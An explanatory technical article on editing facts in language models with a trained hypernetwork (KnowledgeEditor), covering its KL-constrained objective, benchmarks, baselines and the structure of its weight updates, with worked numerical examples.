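# Editing facts in language models with a trained hypernetwork: constraints, paraphrases and what the weight updates show

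## What it means to edit a fact stored in a model's weights

Knowledge editing means changing a language model's answer to one question, without changing its other answers, by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) gives the example of a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. The paper's editor, KnowledgeEditor, took in the question, the wrong answer and the right one, and produced a change to the weights. The edited model answered "Windhoek" to both the original question and a reworded version, and its answers about other facts stayed the same.

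Some errors of this kind date from training, and others appear later because the world changes after the weights are fixed. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model trained in 2019 that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK.

### Weights, loss and gradient

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of numbers, which make up most of the model's weights. BART-base, the small model that De Cao and colleagues edited for question answering, has 139 million weights. The model produces a probability distribution, which gives each possible output a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to one. The user normally sees the most probable answer. If the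 model gets Namibia's capital wrong, it has given "Namibia" a higher probability than "Windhoek" as the answer to that question. The model's knowledge is spread over many weights and components, so there is no single entry for Namibia that someone could find and overwrite.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the desired answer has little probability. The usual choice is $-\log p(a \mid x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the input, $a$ the desired answer and $\theta$ all the weights. If the desired answer "Windhoek" has probability 0.02, the loss is about 3.9; at 0.9, it is about 0.1. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one pass from the output back through the layers. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight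 a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Most language models are trained in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, worked with T5, which learned by filling gaps in sentences such as one about President Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with answers. Roberts and colleagues then asked T5 questions like "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?" with no document to consult. They call this closed-book question answering, after exams in which students may bring no notes. Editing research favours closed-book tasks because the model has only the question to read, so a different answer to the same question has to come from different weights.

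### Why not train the model again?

The direct way to fix a wrong fact is to correct the training data and retrain the model from scratch. De Cao and colleagues consider this often unfeasible, because pretraining is so expensive that few groups could reproduce it. Retraining also might not work, since Roberts and colleagues point out that the standard training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

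Fine-tuning on the correction alone takes far less compute, often only a few gradient steps. But a gradient computed from the Namibia question holds no information about how the same weights affect other questions. Each step changes whichever weights raise the probability of "Windhoek", including weights that unrelated answers depend on. Mitchell and colleagues say that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, meaning that the model fits the example in a way that carries over badly to other inputs. They say it changes unrelated answers and fails to correct the answers to rewordings of the original question.

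Both failures appear in comparisons by De Cao and colleagues. When they fine-tuned every layer of their question-answering model until the target answer changed, only 67.6% of its other answers stayed the same. Fine-tuning just the first layer of a fact-checking model preserved 99.4% of its other verdicts, but the model gave the new verdict for only 42.2% of paraphrases.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, dispute that fine-tuning itself is at fault. They found that earlier studies usually trained on one correction until the model had memorised it before moving to the next, so later corrections overwrote earlier ones. They instead cycled through all the corrections repeatedly, as ordinary training does. With 1,000 corrections to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the success rate of one fine-tuning variant rose from 75.3% to 99.7%. This is good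 evidence against dismissing fine-tuning when many corrections are available at once. It is weaker evidence about a single correction, because there is nothing else to cycle through and the two procedures become nearly the same.

### A network that outputs weight changes

KnowledgeEditor replaces the hand-written update rule of fine-tuning with a learned one. It is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, or a change to them. In one experiment in *HyperNetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le (2016) used a compact hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters to generate the 12,544 weights of one layer in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The digit network reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% with conventionally trained weights.

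Ha and colleagues generated a layer's weights from scratch, whereas an editor starts with a trained model and outputs only a change to its weights, which depends on the correction being made. This approach is closer to an older idea they cite, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "fast weights" of the early 1990s, in which one network produces context-dependent weight changes for another.

A hypernetwork can learn to edit a model without examples of good weight changes. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) explains that hypernetworks learn from the task itself, with a training loss that measures how well the target network performs with the weights it receives. Training a hypernetwork as an editor involves applying its proposed change to the base model (the language model being edited), checking the resulting answers, and adjusting the editor's own parameters accordingly. A constraint limits how much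 the base model's other outputs may change. The base model's original weights stay fixed during training, so the model needs no special preparation for editing.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, sort editing methods into four families. Memory-based methods keep corrections in an external store, and classifier-based methods decide for each input whether a correction applies; both preserve the original weights. Knowledge-based methods locate the weights associated with a fact and then change them. The fourth family, hypernetwork editors, includes *HiEdit* (2026), which uses small auxiliary networks to turn fine-tuning gradients into weight updates, and *PropMEND* (2025), which builds on an earlier hypernetwork editor.

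### The task, stated formally

An edit starts from an input $x$, the base model's current top answer $y$, and a target answer $a$. In the opening example, these are "What is the capital of Namibia?", "Namibia" and "Windhoek". The editor must find new weights $\theta'$ to replace the original weights $\theta$ without changing the model's architecture.

Two sets of inputs say what else should happen. The paraphrase set $P^x$ holds inputs with the same meaning as $x$, and by convention $x$ itself. The control set $O^x$ holds other inputs, whose answers should stay put. Writing $\arg\max_c$ for "the answer $c$ with the highest probability", an ideal edit satisfies

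$$\arg\max_c\, p(c \mid \hat{x}, \theta') = a \quad \text{for every } \hat{x} \in P^x,$$

$$\arg\max_c\, p(c \mid x', \theta') = \arg\max_c\, p(c \mid x', \theta) \quad \text{for every } x' \in O^x.$$

When someone makes an edit, the editor receives $x$, $y$ and $a$ but no paraphrases, which De Cao and colleagues used only for training and evaluation.

The control set is a finite sample of the other inputs the model could receive, so an edit that scores perfectly on it can still damage predictions elsewhere. Some questions also fit neither set. "Which country has Windhoek as its capital?" is not a paraphrase of the original question, but its answer depends on the same fact. De Cao and colleagues want predictions to change wherever a revised fact has an influence, which would include such questions, but their formal version of this aim requires predictions for everything except the original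 question and its paraphrases to stay unchanged.

Three measures follow from the definition. Later papers usually name the property behind each one, in the terms given in the last column.

| Measure | Inputs tested | An answer counts when it matches | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | the edited input $x$ | the target $a$ | reliability |
| Equivalence accuracy | the paraphrase set $P^x$ | the target $a$ | generality, or paraphrase consistency |
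| Retain accuracy | the control set $O^x$ | the original model's answer, right or wrong | locality |

Retain accuracy can fall even when ordinary accuracy does not. A model could lose ten correct answers and gain ten others, which would change twenty answers but leave its accuracy the same. De Cao and colleagues defend the stricter measure because a company may have tested a model's predictions extensively before using it, and an edit that changes them undoes that work. They report the relative fall in accuracy separately, as performance deterioration.

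Retain accuracy still misses changes that stop short of altering the top answer. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, catches these by comparing whole distributions. For a control input $x'$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_c p(c \mid x', \theta)\, \log \frac{p(c \mid x', \theta)}{p(c \mid x', \theta')}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 before an edit. If the probability falls to 0.8, the verdict stays the same and the divergence is about 0.04. If it falls to 0.4, the verdict flips and the divergence is about 0.55. But a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 also flips the verdict, with a divergence below 0.001, so an edit can keep KL divergence very low and still change answers on which the model was close to undecided.

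These definitions don't require either the stored fact or its replacement to be true. The stored "fact" is whatever the model answers, and the target is whatever the person making the edit asks for. An editor that can install "Windhoek" can install a falsehood the same way, a misuse De Cao and colleagues warn about. Their evaluations also rely on this ability, since most of their test edits are not corrections.

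### The two test beds of 2021

De Cao and colleagues tested KnowledgeEditor on two tasks. One has only two possible answers and the other has an open-ended range of them.

The fact-checking task uses *FEVER*, a collection of 185,445 short claims by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018). Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, then altered them, for example by negating a claim or swapping one entity for another. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For example, the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is refuted. De Cao and colleagues used a version from *KILT*, a benchmark collection by Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020). This version has only supported and refuted claims, with 104,966 for training and 10,444 for validation.

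The base model here was BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, fine-tuned to output the probability that a claim is true. It received only the claim, without evidence, and classified 77.1% of claims correctly, close to the 78.9% that Petroni and colleagues report for a BART model more than three times the size. For the target of each edit, De Cao and colleagues flipped the label from true to false or the reverse. Since about three-quarters of the model's verdicts were correct, a flip usually replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one.

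For question answering, De Cao and colleagues used zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), Levy, Seo and colleagues built this dataset from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Crowd workers wrote question templates for each type of relation, such as "Who is X's spouse?" and "Who did X marry?", and a program filled in the names. After quality checks, 1,192 templates remained for 120 relations. Because the dataset has several wordings of the same question, it is well suited to testing whether an edit survives rephrasing. FEVER has no such paraphrases, so De Cao and colleagues generated some by machine translation.

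In Levy and colleagues' original zsRE dataset, each question came with a sentence to read, and the relations in the test set did not occur in training. De Cao and colleagues dropped the sentence and re-split the data so that the same kinds of relation appear in both the 244,173 training instances and the 27,644 validation instances. They fine-tuned BART-base on this version, and its answers exactly matched the reference 22.1% of the time. Petroni and colleagues had measured 9.1% for the larger BART on the original, harder split.

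Exact matching rejects some acceptable answers. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that it had marked wrong on another question set, only 62% were real errors. The rest were phrased differently, were correct but missing from the reference list, or belonged to questions with no clear answer. Even allowing generously for this, BART-base got most zsRE questions wrong. High retain accuracy on zsRE therefore mostly means that an edit has left the model's other mistakes in place.

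Choosing targets was harder than for FEVER because a free-text answer has no opposite. A random string would make a poor test, since a plausible replacement for a head of state is another person. De Cao and colleagues took their targets from the model itself using beam search, which builds an answer token by token, keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step, and ends with a short ranked list. The top entry is the model's answer, and they used every lower entry as a target. They acknowledge that a lower entry may be the wrong type of answer, though its high probability makes that unlikely.

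These edits are probably easier than real ones because the model already gives each target a substantial probability, and the edit only has to raise it above that of the current top answer. A real correction may involve a name that the model barely connects with the question, such as that of a minister appointed after training ended. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues list this as a general weakness of hypernetwork editors, which train on synthetic edits and have limited ability to handle realistic mistakes outside that distribution.

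## Training the editor: change one answer, hold the others

The definition of an ideal edit compares top answers. A small change to the weights usually leaves the top answer unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the definition can't be used for training. De Cao and colleagues therefore replaced both conditions with quantities that change smoothly, namely the loss on the target answer and the KL divergence on control inputs.

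### The objective

Write $g$ for the editor and $\phi$ for its parameters, so that the edited weights are

$$\theta' = \theta + g(x, y, a; \phi).$$

For each edit in the training data, the aim is

$$\min_\phi \sum_{\hat{x} \in P^x} \mathcal{L}(\theta'; \hat{x}, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{C}(\theta, \theta'; O^x) \le m.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the target answer. The editor receives only $x$, but the sum runs over the whole paraphrase set. Training therefore favours weight changes that also work for rewordings not in the editor's input. The constraint $\mathcal{C}$ adds up the KL divergences over the control set, and the margin $m$ is the largest total allowed. In their appendix, De Cao and colleagues divide the sum by the number of control inputs, which turns $m$ into a limit on the average divergence per input. The examples below use the average.

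An editor could satisfy either half of the objective alone without being useful. It could satisfy the constraint perfectly by leaving the weights unchanged, or get a very low loss on the Namibia edit by making the model answer "Windhoek" to every question. Satisfying both halves requires weight changes that make the target answer more likely while changing other outputs very little.

### Why the limit applies to outputs

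A cheaper way to protect other answers is to limit how far the weights move. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, took this route a few months before KnowledgeEditor. They started from a limit on how much the model's average loss on unmodified facts could rise, but found it too expensive to enforce. They replaced it with a limit on distance in weight space:

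$$\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert \le \delta.$$

They tried two ways of measuring the distance. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared weight changes, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single weight. The $L_\infty$ version gave more stable results. It is also easy to enforce during fine-tuning: after each gradient step, any weight more than $\delta$ from its original value is moved back to the edge of the permitted range.

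Limiting how far the weights move relies on similar weights giving similar outputs, and De Cao and colleagues object that a tiny change in weights can produce completely different outputs for many inputs. In a toy model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the output $100u + 0.01v$, moving $u$ by 0.01 changes the output by 1, while moving $v$ by the same amount changes it by 0.0001. A limit on distance restricts both moves equally, but a limit on the change in output allows a large move in $v$ and almost none in $u$.

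Zhu and colleagues measured what their limit cost on T-REx, a collection of facts paired with Wikipedia sentences, in which BERT-base had to fill in a missing word. The pretrained model got 28.85% of the facts right. They then changed 32 facts by fine-tuning the first layer:

| Largest change allowed per weight | Accuracy on the 32 changed facts | Accuracy on the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
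| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |
| no limit | 75.00% | 0.30% |

The limit clearly helps, since without it the model lost nearly all the other facts. But every increase in accuracy on the changed facts came with a loss on the others. The largest setting in the table that left the other facts nearly intact barely changed the 32 facts.

### Making the objective computable

Solving the constrained problem exactly is intractable for a neural network. De Cao and colleagues used Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the constraint into the quantity that training optimises:

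$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \sum_{\hat{x} \in P^x} \mathcal{L}(\theta'; \hat{x}, a) + \lambda\,(\mathcal{C} - m).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily a breach of the constraint counts. If $\mathcal{C}$ is above $m$, the bracket is positive and the whole expression grows without bound as $\lambda$ increases, so no editor that breaches the constraint can be the minimum. If $\mathcal{C}$ is below $m$, the bracket is negative and the maximum is at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the loss on the target.

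In practice, training takes small steps on both sides. The editor's parameters move to lower the expression, and the multiplier moves to raise it. With plain gradient steps of size $\eta$, the multiplier's update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathcal{C} - m)\bigr).$$

The multiplier therefore grows while the constraint is violated and shrinks once the constraint is met with some margin. De Cao and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to recent gradients, with learning rates of 0.0003 for the editor and 0.1 for the multiplier.

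Computing $\mathcal{C}$ exactly would require running the edited model on every control input at every training step. For FEVER, that could mean more than 100,000 claims for a single edit. De Cao and colleagues instead estimated the divergence from a random sample of control inputs at each step. The estimate is right on average but varies from sample to sample.

For question answering, the KL divergence can't be computed exactly, even for one control input. The formula sums over every possible output, and while a fact-checking model has only two, a question-answering model can produce any string of tokens, so the sum has infinitely many terms. De Cao and colleagues summed over only the answers that beam search finds, which usually hold most of the probability. This approximation misses changes among the other answers.

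*Beyond Local Edits* (2026) uses a similar shortcut. It computes the divergence between the original and edited models over only the $k$ most probable tokens, after rescaling each model's probabilities for those tokens to sum to one. Using the full vocabulary takes much more computation and may constrain improbable tokens more than necessary. The method starts with a small $k$ so that the edit is learned quickly, then increases it to preserve more of the original distribution.

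KnowledgeEditor's training also becomes stricter over time, but through the margin. The margin should end up small, but if it starts too small, few weight changes satisfy it and training may never converge. De Cao and colleagues therefore started with a loose margin and multiplied it by 0.8 whenever more than 90% of edits succeeded on validation data, a method they call margin annealing. The margin fell from 0.1 to 0.001 for FEVER and from 0.001 to 0.00001 for zsRE. The much stricter range for zsRE fits their observation that small weight changes can reorder a list of generated answers, whereas a true-or-false probability can change a lot before the predicted label does. Training on four 12-gigabyte graphics cards took about one day for fact-checking and three days for question answering.

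### A worked example

Take again an edit that lowers a control claim's probability of "true" from 0.9 to 0.8, and so raises "false" from 0.1 to 0.2, without changing the verdict. To three decimal places, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.106 - 0.069 = 0.037.$$

If this divergence is typical of the sampled claims, the edit satisfies the initial margin of 0.1, and the multiplier falls or stays at zero. The same edit exceeds the final margin of 0.001 by 0.036. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 would then raise the multiplier by 0.0036. Adam rescales the step, so the multiplier rises faster when the divergence stays over the limit. As the multiplier grows, the editor's updates put more weight on reducing the divergence.

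With a margin of 0.1, the probability of "true" could fall from 0.9 to about 0.72, but with a margin of 0.001 it could fall only to about 0.886. Each reduction multiplies the margin by 0.8, so going from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 21 reductions. After 20, the margin is $0.1 \times 0.8^{20}$, or about 0.00115, and the next brings it to about 0.00092. The zsRE range also spans a factor of 100, so it takes the same number of reductions.

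The final constraint is therefore much stricter than requiring the model to keep the same verdict. De Cao and colleagues wanted the stricter constraint because some applications use the model's probabilities directly and would need recalibrating if an edit shifted them.

### Testing the output constraint

To test whether the output constraint mattered, De Cao and colleagues trained their hypernetwork with an $L_2$ limit on the weight change instead of the KL limit on outputs. They also ran Zhu and colleagues' method on the same base models, choosing the $L_\infty$ limit that gave the highest sum of success rate and retain accuracy.

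| Method | FEVER: success | FEVER: retained | zsRE: success | zsRE: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork, KL constraint | 98.80% | 98.14% | 94.65% | 98.73% |
| Hypernetwork, $L_2$ constraint | 99.10% | 45.10% | 99.10% | 46.66% |
| Fine-tuning all layers, $L_\infty$ limit | 100.0% | 94.07% | 80.65% | 95.56% |

With the $L_2$ constraint, the edits succeeded but changed more than half of the other answers. On FEVER, which has only two possible verdicts, random guessing would have preserved more of them. The fact-checking model's accuracy fell by 35.29% of its original value, from 77.1% to about 50%. A weight change that gave the new verdict to almost every claim would produce this pattern, and the 99.01% score on paraphrases is consistent with this explanation.

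This is strong evidence that the hypernetwork needs some training signal about other outputs, but weaker evidence against limits on weight distance in general. The result depends on where the limit is set, since a tight enough limit preserves every answer by forbidding any change. In the last row of the table, fine-tuning with a weight limit preserved about 95% of answers. One likely reason for the gap is that fine-tuning stops as soon as the answer changes, whereas a hypernetwork trains over many thousands of updates and can learn to use all the movement the limit permits. The limit did make edits less reliable on zsRE, where fine-tuning failed to install the target in almost one case out of five.

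More recent work suggests that a limit in weight space can do well if it accounts for what each movement does to the outputs. For small changes, KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta' - \theta)^\top F\,(\theta' - \theta),$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, records how strongly movement in each direction affects the model's output probabilities. A plain $L_2$ limit amounts to assuming that all directions matter equally. Zhu and colleagues derived a similar expression for their original loss constraint, but the rough approximation of $F$ that they tried did no better than the $L_\infty$ limit.

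*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) returned to the idea with a better approximation. The method first measures curvature, or how sharply the loss on a set of reference texts rises as the weights move in a given direction. It then fine-tunes the model on the corrections, removing from each gradient step the part that points in high-curvature directions. It needs to calculate the curvature only once and can reuse the result for many later edits.

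Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 zsRE edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With a question-answering context in the prompt, the edited model gave an acceptable answer to 80.5% of the edited questions, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 73.5% before editing and 50.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. These results support protecting outputs, although the method used neither a hypernetwork nor an explicit KL term. They measure broad abilities rather than whether individual answers stay the same.

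### Constraint or fixed penalty

KL divergence had already served to protect other outputs in *Editable Neural Networks* by Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020). Their method, Editable Training, has no separate editor. It trains the base model itself so that a few ordinary gradient steps are enough to correct a mistake with little damage elsewhere. At each training step, the procedure makes a trial edit, measures the results, and adjusts the model's starting weights by backpropagating through the edit. The objective is a weighted sum:

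$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + c_{\text{edit}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + c_{\text{loc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}.$$

The three terms measure performance on the original task, failure of the trial edit, and KL divergence on other inputs. The coefficients $c_{\text{edit}}$ and $c_{\text{loc}}$ stay fixed throughout training.

Sinitsin and colleagues measured how much one edit changed the test error rate on CIFAR-10, a small image-classification dataset. With the best editing rule, the average change was 1.77 percentage points for a normally trained network. Editable Training with $c_{\text{loc}} = 0.01$ cut this to 0.86 points and left the error rate before editing at about 6.3%. Raising $c_{\text{loc}}$ to 0.1 cut the change to 0.65 points but raised the error rate before editing to 7.19%. Editable Training took about 2.5 times as long as normal training.

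De Cao and colleagues object that this approach requires compute-intensive special training of the base model, and that its objective penalises divergence without requiring it to stay below a limit. Results in the original paper partly address the first objection. Sinitsin and colleagues also adapted existing image classifiers in under 48 hours on one graphics card, so the method doesn't require training from scratch. It does require changing the model before anyone can edit it, whereas KnowledgeEditor doesn't.

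Later editors also used a fixed penalty, as Editable Training had. Mitchell and colleagues train their editor on a weighted sum of the edit loss and a KL term, and *PropMEND* does the same, computing the KL term on a randomly chosen question from another dataset. *EMSEdit* (2025) departs further from KnowledgeEditor by replacing the KL term with a penalty on the squared size of the weight updates, because computing the KL term slows training. The 2021 results with $L_2$ are a reason to check the locality of such an editor carefully, although they came from a different architecture and used a limit instead of a penalty.

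In *Position* (2025), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien describe a fixed penalty, $\mathcal{L} + c\,\mathcal{C}$, as the Lagrangian with its multiplier frozen at $c$. The Lagrangian's extra term, $-cm$, is then constant, so it doesn't change where the minimum is. With a constraint, we choose how much divergence is acceptable and training finds the multiplier, whereas with a penalty we choose how much edit loss one unit of divergence is worth and accept whatever divergence results.

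Choosing the coefficient can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none met the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 met it. They note that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient. Useful coefficients also vary greatly between tasks. Sinitsin and colleagues used 0.01 for their locality term on CIFAR-10 and 100 for machine translation.

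Sometimes no coefficient works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit, say 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, but the penalised version, $\cos x + c \sin x$, has its minimum at one end of the range for every $c$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x = 1$ exceeds the limit. If $c$ is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. Plain alternating steps on the Lagrangian don't converge on this problem either, unless the multiplier's updates are damped.

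A constraint is probably less useful to editors in practice than these examples suggest. Someone still has to choose KnowledgeEditor's final margin, and a divergence of 0.001 doesn't translate directly into a number of changed answers. Annealing tightens the margin only when edits are succeeding, so how strict the constraint becomes depends partly on edit success. De Cao and colleagues compared a KL constraint with an $L_2$ constraint but not with a fixed KL penalty, so their results don't show how much the adjustable multiplier contributed.

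The constrained form is still in use. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to in-context editing, which supplies the correction in the model's input. The method maximises edit success subject to two limits, one on failures to carry the edit over to paraphrases and one on lost answers. KnowledgeEditor instead includes paraphrases in the objective it minimises, without setting a required level of performance on them.

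### What training cannot promise for a new edit

Even when training satisfies the constraint exactly, it limits only the average divergence, so individual answers can still change. Suppose the average over 1,000 control claims is 0.001, for a total of 1. Moving one claim from a 0.9 probability of "true" to just under 0.5 uses about 0.37 of that total. Two such answers could flip within the limit if the others did not change, and claims on which the model was nearly undecided could flip while adding almost no divergence. KnowledgeEditor's training also uses a single multiplier for all edits, so a damaging edit can go unnoticed among many harmless ones.

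The average covers only sampled training inputs. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data, and that a fixed penalty is no better at preventing this. They add that noisy estimates from small samples can keep the multipliers from settling.

The multiplier and the margin are used only during training. After that, the editor reads a correction and outputs a weight change without measuring the divergence it causes. Zhu and colleagues' method enforces its limit on every edit, but that limit applies to the weights and doesn't bound the effect on the answers. To find out how a new edit has affected other answers, one has to run the edited model on control inputs and compare its outputs with the original model's.

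## From one correction to a weight update: inside KnowledgeEditor

Once the editor is trained, each edit requires computing the base model's fine-tuning gradient for the target answer and running the editor on the text of the correction. The editor's output determines how to rescale the gradient and what to add to it.

### From text to a vector

De Cao and colleagues join the input $x$, the current answer $y$ and the target $a$ into one text and feed it to a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes a text one token at a time, updating a fixed-length list of numbers at each step. KnowledgeEditor runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards, each with a list of 128 numbers. A small feed-forward network, which is a few matrix multiplications with simple nonlinear functions between them, then condenses the two final lists into a single vector, $h$.

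From here on, the editor's predictions depend only on $h$. The gradient comes from the loss on $a$ given $x$, so the old answer $y$ can affect the update only through $h$.

### The update formula

Take one weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Five small feed-forward networks each receive $h$. Two of them output $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which have one number per row of $W$. Another two output $\gamma$ and $\delta$, which have one number per column, and the last outputs a single number, $\eta$. The change to the matrix is

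$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\,\bigl(\hat\alpha \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L} + \hat\beta\bigr), \qquad \hat\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha)\,\gamma^\top, \quad \hat\beta = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta)\,\delta^\top.$$

De Cao and colleagues describe the weight update as a gated sum of a scaled gradient and a bias. The gradient $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}$ has one entry for each entry of the weight matrix $W$, and $\odot$ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry.

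The matrix $\hat\alpha$ is a mask that rescales the gradient. Softmax turns $\alpha$ into positive numbers that add up to one, so giving one row a larger share leaves less for the others. The mask's entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th share times $\gamma_j$, which can be any real number. The mask therefore has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

The bias $\hat\beta$ is built the same way but doesn't multiply the gradient, so it can change a weight even where the gradient is zero. It is unrelated to the bias terms in the base model. The gate $\sigma(\eta) = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales the whole update. Each matrix has its own gate, so the editor can leave some matrices almost unchanged and put most of an edit into others.

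The update reduces to an ordinary gradient step when all the entries of $\alpha$ are equal, all the entries of $\gamma$ are the same negative number and the bias is zero. $\Delta W$ is then the gradient times a negative constant. The constant has to be negative because the gradient points towards higher loss and $\Delta W$ is added to the weights.

### Why the editor predicts vectors

A 768 by 768 matrix, the size BERT-base uses in its attention layers, has 589,824 entries. An editor that mapped the matrix's whole gradient to a whole update through a single linear layer would need one weight for every pair of input and output entries. That is $589{,}824^2$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ weights, roughly 2,500 times as many as BART-base has in total.

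Restricting the output to a rank-one matrix doesn't solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that a linear map from the full gradient to a rank-one update still needs $2d^3$ weights for a $d$ by $d$ matrix. At $d = 768$ this comes to about 906 million.

KnowledgeEditor avoids both problems because its networks never take the gradient as input. They predict four vectors of 768 numbers and one gate, 3,073 numbers in all, and the gradient is used only in the entry-by-entry multiplication. The reduction is greater for larger matrices because the count depends on rows plus columns instead of rows times columns. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, which has 100 million entries, KnowledgeEditor would predict only 40,001 numbers.

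*MEND* (Mitchell, 2022), a code repository, includes an adapted version of KnowledgeEditor that merges the five networks for each matrix into one and splits its output into five parts. By default, the merged network has 1,024 inputs and a hidden layer of 128 units, for a total of about 530,000 parameters, slightly fewer than the 768 by 768 matrix it edits. The code also multiplies every update by a constant missing from the published formula. The default is 0.001, but Mitchell set it to 1.

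### A two-by-two example

Suppose the gradient for a tiny weight matrix is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the editor predicts $\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha) = (0.75,\ 0.25)$, $\gamma = (-1,\ 2)$, a bias of zero and a gate of 0.1. The mask is

$$\hat\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \times (-1) & 0.75 \times 2 \\ 0.25 \times (-1) & 0.25 \times 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & 1.5 \\ -0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

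Multiplying it by the gradient entry by entry and then by the gate gives

$$\Delta W = 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & 0 \\ -0.25 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.15 & 0 \\ -0.025 & -0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both weights in the first column move against the gradient, which lowers the loss on the target. The bottom-right weight moves the other way. Its gradient is $-1$, so raising it would lower the loss, but the update reduces it by 0.05. To a first approximation, the loss changes by the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its weight:

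$$2(-0.15) + 1(-0.025) + (-1)(-0.05) = -0.275.$$

An ordinary gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 would have lowered the loss by about 0.6. Training can still favor the editor's smaller reduction if moving the bottom-right weight in the opposite direction from the gradient step preserves answers in the control set. An update's direction can therefore differ greatly from the gradient's, and De Cao and colleagues compared the two on real edits.

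### What the mask can't do

The formula also implies a limit on what the mask can do. Because each entry of the mask is a row factor times a column factor, multiplying by it is the same as multiplying whole rows and then whole columns of the gradient:

$$\hat\alpha \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \mathrm{diag}(\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha))\; \nabla_W \mathcal{L}\; \mathrm{diag}(\gamma),$$

where $\mathrm{diag}$ puts a vector's entries on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental finding.

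The mask can't change a weight whose gradient is zero, like the top-right one in the example. The row factors are always positive, so a negative $\gamma_j$ reverses the sign of every nonzero gradient entry in column $j$, and the mask can't reverse one of them without reversing the others. For a 768 by 768 matrix, only 1,535 independent values determine the mask's 589,824 entries.

Any other change has to come from the bias. If the editor in the example had also predicted $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$ and $\delta = (0,\ 1)$, the bias would have added 0.05 to each weight in the second column after gating. The top-right weight would then have risen by 0.05, and the bottom-right weight would not have changed. But the bias has rank one too, so it can add only one pattern across the columns, scaled by a positive amount that can differ between rows.

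*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) summarises KnowledgeEditor as a network that maps the edit to a rank-one mask over the gradient. This description leaves out the only part of the update that can change a weight with zero gradient. Readers could also take it to mean that the update itself has rank one, which is usually wrong. A rank-one mask rescales the gradient's rows and columns, which leaves its rank unchanged when the scaling factors are nonzero.

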